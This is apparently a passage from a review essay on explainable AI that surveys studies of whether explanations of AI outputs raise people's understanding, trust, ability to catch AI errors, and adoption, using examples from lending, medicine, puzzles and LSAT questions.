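Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heatmaps explaining the outputs of seven AI systems, including one that assessed credit risk and one that looked for defects in circuit boards. Each person saw every picture both alone and with a text on how to read it, written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" on a scale from one to five. With the text, the average rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Ratings of trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01, and almost all of this increase was statistically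 associated with the increase in rated understanding.

These ratings show that people felt they understood more, but Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict an output or notice a mistake. A fluent text that misread the heatmap might have raised the ratings just as much, and the experiment did not include such texts for comparison. The link between understanding and trust is also uncertain, because each participant rated both, so anything that improved their general impression of the system could have raised both ratings.

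The texts also included information that wasn't explanation. The one about circuit boards ended by reporting that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That result is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how the model works, yet the text that included it produced the largest gain in rated understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

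In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion directly. They asked people to imagine lending money on an online platform where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. A spreadsheet listed 16 loan requests, and the shading of each cell showed how much that entry had contributed to the prediction, as measured by its Shapley value. The researchers watched 40 people work with the spreadsheet and ran the study online with another 107. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had examined it, much as people do after trying to explain how a zip works.

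A difficult exam can lower the confidence of someone who understood well, so the drop does not show how much people had overestimated their understanding in the first rating. But Chromik and colleagues describe how the shading could mislead users. Each row explains one prediction, and users have to work out the model's general behaviour for themselves. Someone who sees that a bad credit record raised the risk in four rows may conclude that it always has about the same effect, when the effect may depend on the borrower's other details.

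### Short explanations of complex models

The loan applicant's Shapley values have this problem. Her low income counts for 8 points before her debts are considered and 14 points after, but its Shapley value is only the average, 11, which doesn't show that low income matters more in combination with debt. The bank could report the interaction as well, but a model with forty inputs has 780 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three.

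Comprehensibility and faithfulness therefore conflict. A short explanation of a complex model has to leave out or distort most of what the model does, while a more complete one soon becomes too long to follow, as happened with the eight weights in the apartment experiment. So in *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) judge separately how accurately an explanation describes the model and how relevant it is to a human audience.

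An incomplete explanation is often less of a problem than an inaccurate one. Buijsman points out that heatmaps and counterfactuals correctly describe part of a model's behaviour, even though a heatmap does not show why the highlighted area mattered. He sees more reason to doubt decision trees and simple formulas that approximate the model, because they may describe it wrongly.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

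The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that explanations of such models "must be wrong", because an explanation that agreed with the model in every case would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it matches the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false account of their cases and have no way of knowing it.

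Rudin proposes instead building a model that people can read, so that the model is its own explanation. For example, she compares COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with three if-then rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The rules predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does.

A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, but people may still not understand it. The eight-feature apartment model was interpretable by most definitions, but people who saw its weights were the worst at predicting its output. Rudin's proposal is more useful to an auditor who has time to study the model than to a user who glances at it between decisions.

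Her proposal also depends on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues argue that simple, accurate models exist for many real-world datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes evidence for and against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks from biology and drug research. They found that combinations of many trees predicted better than single trees and rule lists, but that the loss from using an interpretable model was limited. A study of public policy problems found no direct trade-off.

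How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model probably depends on the task. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), complex models can have an advantage when the pattern to be learned is complex and there is enough varied data. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 kinds of interpretable model on a large collection of datasets because, they say, practitioners have little systematic evidence about how such models perform. Even a limited loss matters to a bank deciding on 100,000 loans, where one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions. But the bank can measure the loss by building both kinds of model and comparing them on past loans. A company that wants a chatbot doesn't have this choice, since nobody has built one that a person can read like a points table.

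### Can a false explanation give understanding?

Some philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations are partly false but argue that they can still be useful. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to the objection that such explanations are rationalisations, plausible stories made up after the fact. He compares them to idealisations in science, which are deliberate simplifications. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but chemists can use the law to predict how pressure will change with temperature, and its false assumptions remove details that make little difference. Fleisher argues that an explanation can likewise give adequate understanding of an AI model without matching it perfectly or computing its outputs in a similar way.

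Other philosophers reply that the false parts of an idealisation only make it convenient, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. Either way, a partly false explanation can help someone understand only if its true parts cover what they need to know. The 11 points would help an applicant who wants to know whether income or debt mattered more, but could mislead one who wants to know how much paying off her debts would help.

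Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has never required strict truth, but she distinguishes successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. She concludes that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods do not yet qualify as successful idealisations. Recipients could more easily understand an explanation's limits, as Mittelstadt and colleagues require, if the explanation stated them. The red message in the apartment experiment stated one known weakness of the model, and people who saw it were better at correcting the inflated prices.

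## Do explanations make people trust AI systems more?

Many researchers assume that explanations make people trust AI systems more. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, found that of 172 papers that discussed trust in AI, 108 linked it to the ethical principles of transparency and explainability. The next most common principles, accountability and reliability, came up in 23 papers each. Many of the papers assumed that explanations would "build trust", but few had evidence for it. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, collected similar statements, such as "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability" and the claim that explainability "will also enhance trust at the user side".

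Kästner and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the claim that explanations increase trust. If a loan officer learns how the bank's model reaches its outputs, and this fits her idea of a good decision process, she has a reason to trust the model. She has a reason to trust it less, however, if she learns that it counts the applicant's postcode. Some of the papers they quote allow for this by claiming only that explanations lead to "appropriate trust", which would be low for a bad system. Duenser and Douglas report an argument that transparency makes trust less necessary, because people need trust when they cannot check what a system is doing. An officer who could check every step would hardly need to trust the model.

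### The average correlation is weak

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results for the years 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Their random-effects model allows the true correlation to differ from study to study.

A correlation of 0.196 means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). With this correlation, if half the participants in an experiment saw an explanation and trust ratings followed a bell curve, about 58% of those who saw it would report above-average trust, compared with 42% of those who didn't. Researchers would notice this difference, but a company hoping to win over distrustful customers might find it too small to notice.

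The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average correlation. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Given their estimate of the spread, the true correlation would range from about 0.01 in some settings to 0.37 in others, so the average is a poor guide to how much an explanation will affect trust in a particular system.

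Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Averaging their results treats these as measures of the same thing, but people can say they trust a system and still ignore its advice.

Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but their pooled correlation does not separate randomised experiments from surveys in which the same people rate both explainability and trust. Of these, only the experiments could show that explanations increase trust, because the explanation is the only systematic difference between their groups. In the surveys, a good general impression of a system may raise both ratings. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, giving it as 0.194 in some places and calling it "moderate" in some and "weak" in others. By the scale it cites, any correlation below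 0.3 is weak.

### Doctors and medical images

Evidence from medicine looks more favourable at first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI outputs for X-rays, MRI scans and other images. Thirty-three measured trust or confidence explicitly, mostly by asking clinicians to rate it. Of these, 24 reported a positive result, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found that trust fell.

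This count gives a study of three radiologists the same weight as a study of a hundred. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. In 20 of the studies, clinicians rated explanations without a comparison condition. Doctors who see a heatmap and rate their trust at four out of five might have trusted the prediction just as much without the heatmap.

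Even the studies at low risk of bias often don't answer this question. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave high trust ratings to heatmap explanations. Another randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactuals produced the most trust. This shows that the kind of explanation affects trust, but not that any kind increases it compared with no explanation. A third gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system for breast cancer and found no significant effect on their trust.

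### When more explanation means less trust

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) begins with a university class in which some students had stricter graders than others. The students were upset until the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. They were upset again when the instructor published the original and corrected grades side by side.

Kizilcec tested whether this would happen in an online course where 103 learners graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for strict or unreliable graders. One randomly chosen group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short description of how the algorithm adjusted it, and a third saw the description, their peers' individual grades and the adjustments. Everyone then rated how fair and accurate the grading was, how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and how well they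 understood the process. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

Overall, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust, but it did matter for learners whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. When these learners saw only the grade, their trust averaged 3.02, compared with 4.18 for those who got about what they expected. The description closed this gap (3.72 and 3.70), but adding the individual grades reopened it (2.77 and 3.89). Kizilcec suggests that satisfied learners had little reason to study the information, while the extra figures either confused disappointed learners or drew their attention back to the bad result.

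Each group had only 30 to 39 people before the split by expectation. The score also included a rating of understanding, so a confusing page could lower it without making anyone less willing to depend on the algorithm.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the quality of the system as well as the explanation. Participants imagined running a company's social media page for teenagers and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's labels on the screen. The study used three classifiers, including one trained on reversed labels so that it was almost always wrong. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the ones that mattered most to the classifier or ones chosen at random. The table shows the average trust of the 286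 participants included in the analysis, measured with a 19-item questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Faithful highlighting | Random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. With the best classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues think that people expect a system to reason as they do and feel misled when the highlighted words make no sense to them. On the questionnaire, people who saw the best classifier's faithful highlighting reported less trust than those who saw none, but they more often changed a correct label to match the classifier's mistake. This last result is uncertain because each of them had only about one chance to do so.

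Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system as much as possible. The explanation may reveal a fault. This happened in the one imaging study where trust fell, because the heatmaps located prostate lesions poorly. Or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system, in which case the researchers expect trust to stay the same.

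An explanation that people can't make sense of may lower their trust, because they take it as a sign that the system is bad. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier that explained its outputs. When the explanations made little sense to them, participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People could therefore lose trust in a very accurate model with faithful explanations if it relies on patterns they don't recognise.

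### Trust from empty and misleading explanations

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment to a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw fuller ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

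Two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got empty explanations and all ten who got fuller ones. Eight people in the empty group felt that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the fuller group. The content of the fuller explanations may still have increased trust, since six people in that group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the empty group. But neither group's trust could have reflected the algorithm's quality, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, and the fuller explanations described calculations that it never made.

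Eiband and colleagues treat their results as tentative because the groups were small and all the participants had a background in computing. They recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty ones, researchers could not tell whether a rise in trust came from an explanation's content or from its mere presence.

Empty or unfaithful explanations don't always make people trust an AI more. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. People have opinions about songs, as they do about offensive tweets, so they can compare the system's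 output with their own judgement.

When people have only an explanation to go on, a misleading one can lead them to trust a model they would reject if they knew how it worked. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students whether they would trust a model for bail decisions enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender, and hardly any of the students who saw its actual rules trusted it. Most of those who saw an explanation of the same model that left out race and gender did trust it. That explanation agreed with the model's outputs in nearly every case, so checking the agreement would not have exposed the problem. The experiment had only about ten students per group, so it can't show how common this effect is.

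### What a rise in trust shows

If trust can rise for a mock-up and for a model that people would reject on inspection, a rise alone is not evidence that the system is good or that anyone understands it better. Researchers need to know whether trust rises for good systems and falls for bad ones. Suppose a hospital tests two styles of explanation on a good diagnostic system and a bad one, and doctors without explanations rate their trust in both at 3 out of 5. The first style raises both ratings to 4. The second raises the good system's rating to 3.5 and lowers the bad one's to 2. On average, the first style raises trust by one point and the second lowers it by a quarter of a point, but only the second helps doctors tell the systems apart. The first style would also look better in a study that used only the good system.

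Papenmeier and colleagues tested classifiers of different quality. Without explanations, people's trust in the 97% accurate classifier was 0.4 points higher than in the 76% accurate one. When faithful highlighting was provided as an explanation, the difference was only 0.1 points. Each group had only about 32 people, so the narrowing may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped people trust the better classifier more.

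Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how far to trust it. Their pooled correlation covers both, so we can't tell from it how much of the trust came from people making up their own minds. Kästner and colleagues distinguish companies' motives for seeking trust from society's. A company may want people to trust its product whether or not it works, so that more of them use it, and an empty explanation that raises trust would serve that purpose. Society has an interest in people trusting technology that is reliable.

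Enforcement risks making people follow the system when they shouldn't. In the imaging review, six studies explicitly tested for this danger, and only two of them found that explanations made clinicians safer. The results for trust were much more favourable.

Explanations that empower people will sometimes lower their trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model through several explanations instead of a single one chosen for them, and only one student trusted the model. If success were measured by increased trust, this result would count as a failure, even though the students had good reason to distrust the model.

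## Do explanations help people tell when the system is wrong?

The law students' low trust in the bail model matched its quality. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities *calibration*. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them.

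Trust can match a system's average performance and still not help anyone spot its mistakes. Suppose the bank's loan model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones. A loan officer who trusts it equally for both does not know which refusals to check. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because it varies little even where the system's ability varies a lot.

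The outcome for the applicant depends on how the officer responds to the system's answers, which can be measured with two rates. Agreement is the share of the system's right answers that people accept, and recovery is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with right ones. An officer who accepts every answer has 100% agreement and no recovery. An explanation that only makes her more compliant will raise agreement and lower recovery, while one that helps her spot mistakes will raise recovery without lowering agreement.

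Researchers need both rates to tell these effects apart. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations. But its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them follow the system more often would have looked like an improvement.

Even the two rates can mislead, because they count an officer as agreeing with the AI when he would have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, ten of which use a stricter approach. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Researchers count how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

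### Weighing agreement against recovery

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 university students ten hard visual puzzles each. Every puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and the students picked the missing piece from eight options. Twenty students worked alone. The other 80 saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong, and were split into four groups of 20. One group saw only the answers, while the second also saw a language model's explanation, the third a heatmap, and the fourth the AI's probability for each option.

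Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers, compared with 75.8% for students who saw probabilities. However, they recovered from 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for the probability group.

If these rates held for other systems, the better display would depend on how often the system was right. If the system were right 60 times in 100, the explanation group would make 60 × 0.842 + 40 × 0.162 = 57 correct decisions. The table gives the same calculation for more accurate systems.

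| Right answers from the AI, out of 100 | Correct decisions with explanations | Correct decisions with probabilities | Correct decisions by copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 60 |
| 72 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 72 |
| 90 | 77.4 | 72.0 | 90 |

The two displays lead to equally many correct decisions when the gain from people agreeing more often with the AI's right answers equals the loss from their correcting fewer of its wrong ones. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, this happens when 0.084 × *p* = 0.213 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.213 ÷ 0.297, or about 72%. The display with explanations leads to more correct decisions only when the AI is right more often than that.

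In a hospital, accepting a wrong diagnosis may do much more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does five times as much harm, each lost recovery counts five times, and the equation becomes 0.084 × *p* = 5 × 0.213 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1.065 ÷ 1.149, or about 93%. This calculation treats every failure to recover as accepting the AI's wrong answer, although a student could also reject that answer and choose another wrong one.

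The last column of the table shows a further problem with explanations, which increase agreement with the AI. At these rates, they outperform probabilities only when the AI is so accurate that a student who simply copied it would do better than students shown either display.

These rates are only descriptive, because Cohen and colleagues found no significant differences in agreement, recovery or accuracy between the four kinds of AI support, with 20 students in each group. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models and accompanied different puzzles, so the differences in rates may not be due to the displays.

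The pattern reversed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
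| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here, students who saw the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other display, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than problems about shapes. The probabilities were also less informative for the LSAT questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. In addition, the researchers asked the model to explain the option it thought best for the puzzles, but to explain every option briefly for the LSAT questions. Comparing the case for each answer may make it easier for students to notice that the AI has chosen badly. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

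In an earlier experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

### When people are as accurate as the AI

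An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice will still improve their decisions if the AI is much better at the task than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in every earlier study where explanations improved decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it.

They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered LSAT questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

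Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases in the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT answers. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer scored 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

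The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues think participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it get obvious cases wrong.

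### Clinicians and faulty advice

Professionals might recognise a bad explanation more easily than people recruited online. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without.

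Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the bias. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations contained the information a clinician needed to reject the advice, yet they did little or nothing to prevent the drop in accuracy. The participants were reading case descriptions in a survey, and might have looked more carefully at a real patient's scan.

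Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, looked more closely at individual clinicians. Nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one junior doctor estimated how far along the pregnancy was in each of 65 images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the scan with images from the model's training data.

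The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second improvement was not significant. Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they counted as relying on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's own, or ignoring it when it was worse. This rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the increase was not significant either. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

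Results varied between clinicians. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but none of the answers they gave beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would improve. A hospital therefore could not identify in advance which staff would benefit.

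The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally calculate the age from measurements and these had no training in judging it by eye. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days on average, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. A larger study, which Ud Din and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, had a similar result with a more familiar task. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

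### Trust and checking the evidence

A person can also catch an AI's mistake by looking at the evidence behind its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it takes to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or said more research was needed, and they could click to read the two documents the model had worked from.

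One group saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. Overall, people accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

But participants who saw explanations checked less. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without them. Some people seem to have treated the explanation as a summary that made the documents unnecessary. That saves time if the explanation is accurate, but these explanations always supported the verdict, even when it was wrong.

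People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). These correlations are modest and don't show that trust made people careless. Warren and colleagues measured trust at the end, so some participants may have read the documents, found mistakes and lost trust. The paper's figures on trust and reliance also conflict. Across all participants, those with more trust followed the AI more often, but in the separate figures for each of the three groups, they followed it less often.

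People check an answer only if they doubt it at least a little, and a persuasive explanation can remove that doubt.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as diagnosis and spotting fake reviews. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

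The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the people made the AI's results worse. The same experimenters also tested bird identification. The AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. An explanation cannot replace this knowledge, because someone who cannot recognise a sparrow will not learn from a highlighted wing that the AI has named the wrong bird.

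*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a second analysis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The averages were similar to those in the first analysis. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But this time the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

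A p-value this low makes chance an unlikely cause, but the researchers tested many features of the experiments and call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using better AI systems or easier tasks. The AI agents may also have made errors, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

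The two analyses could both be right. The first covered mostly older systems, whose explanations were often heatmaps or lists of weights, while generative AI gives explanations in sentences. The second also had over five times as many results, enough to detect an association that the first could have missed.

Neither analysis shows whether explanations help people spot the AI's mistakes. In the second, Vaccaro and colleagues report the association with explanations only for the gains people made with AI over people working alone. Those gains were larger when the AI was better than the person at the task. Explanations could therefore produce the same result by making people follow a strong AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Ruling this out would require separate results for the AI's right and wrong answers, as in the LSAT experiment.

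### Making mistakes easier to catch

People often accept wrong advice from AI because checking it takes effort. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh this effort against the benefit of checking. Someone using AI to draft an email to her boss has more reason to check its output than someone using it to sort tweets. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier.

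In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. A hard maze takes a while to solve, but a line drawn along the AI's suggested route is quick to check, because a wrong route runs into a wall. They found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify.

Most of the explanations in this section do not make the system's answer easy to check. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the model is right. A loan officer who learns that income added 11 points to an applicant's risk still cannot tell whether the applicant will repay. An easy check is possible only if a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, which is true of mazes and many calculations but rarely of diagnoses.

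When users have no quick way to prove that an answer is right, designers can make the evidence easy to open. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Reading the documents takes time, however, and the documents have to be good. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so some participants judged reliability by whether a text contained statistics.

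In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which means using designs intended to make people think before relying on the AI. For example, people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. The apartment experiments hint at a similar effect, since showing the model's weights did no detectable harm when people had estimated every price before seeing the model.

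Buçinca's participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its display by customer satisfaction would tend to reject those designs. Thinking first also takes time, and it may make people too attached to their own answer. When students in the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues disagreed with the AI, those with the lowest confidence in their initial answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence. Whether resisting the AI helps or harms confident students depends on whether their initial answer is right.

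In 2023, Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the system would give people evidence for and against several options instead of recommending a single answer. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask what in the scan counted for and against it, and then ask the same about heart failure. She would have to reach the diagnosis herself, so she could not simply accept the machine's answer.

Bansal and colleagues ran the closest test among these studies, though only a partial one. They showed some participants arguments for both the AI's answer and its second choice, while the AI still recommended the first. In the pilot study with beer reviews, participants followed wrong advice less often but did worse when the advice was right. In the main study, accuracy did not improve significantly, and fewer participants rated these explanations as useful. The researchers also tried showing the second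 argument only when the AI had low confidence. Participants then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

Removing the recommendation altogether could do more harm. Students solving the visual puzzles got 25% right alone and between 54% and 61% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing evidence for eight different shapes instead might have helped them much less. Miller's proposal is more promising for a doctor who can judge the evidence than for someone who has little idea of the answer.

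The person and the AI could also divide the decisions between them. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of using the AI's answer whenever its first choice was at least ten percentage points more probable than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for the students who saw its probabilities. The calculation reused those 20 students' answers, and nobody has yet tested the rule on a new group. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task also had better results, both compared with people alone (p = 0.005) and compared with the better of the two (p = 0.031).

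Such a rule doesn't require the AI to explain its answers, but it fails when the AI is confidently wrong. On each set of reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI made eight mistakes, one of them in the more confident half of its answers. If the AI had decided that half without human review, nobody could have corrected the mistake. The danger would be greater with the LSAT questions, since the model often gave its wrong answers a very high probability.

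## Do explanations lead people and organisations to adopt AI?

An AI system can't improve diagnoses if hospitals don't buy it or doctors ignore it. For the company that makes it, adoption means sales. A manager who has paid for a forecasting tool wants staff to act on its forecasts, and governments want the productivity gains they expect from AI.

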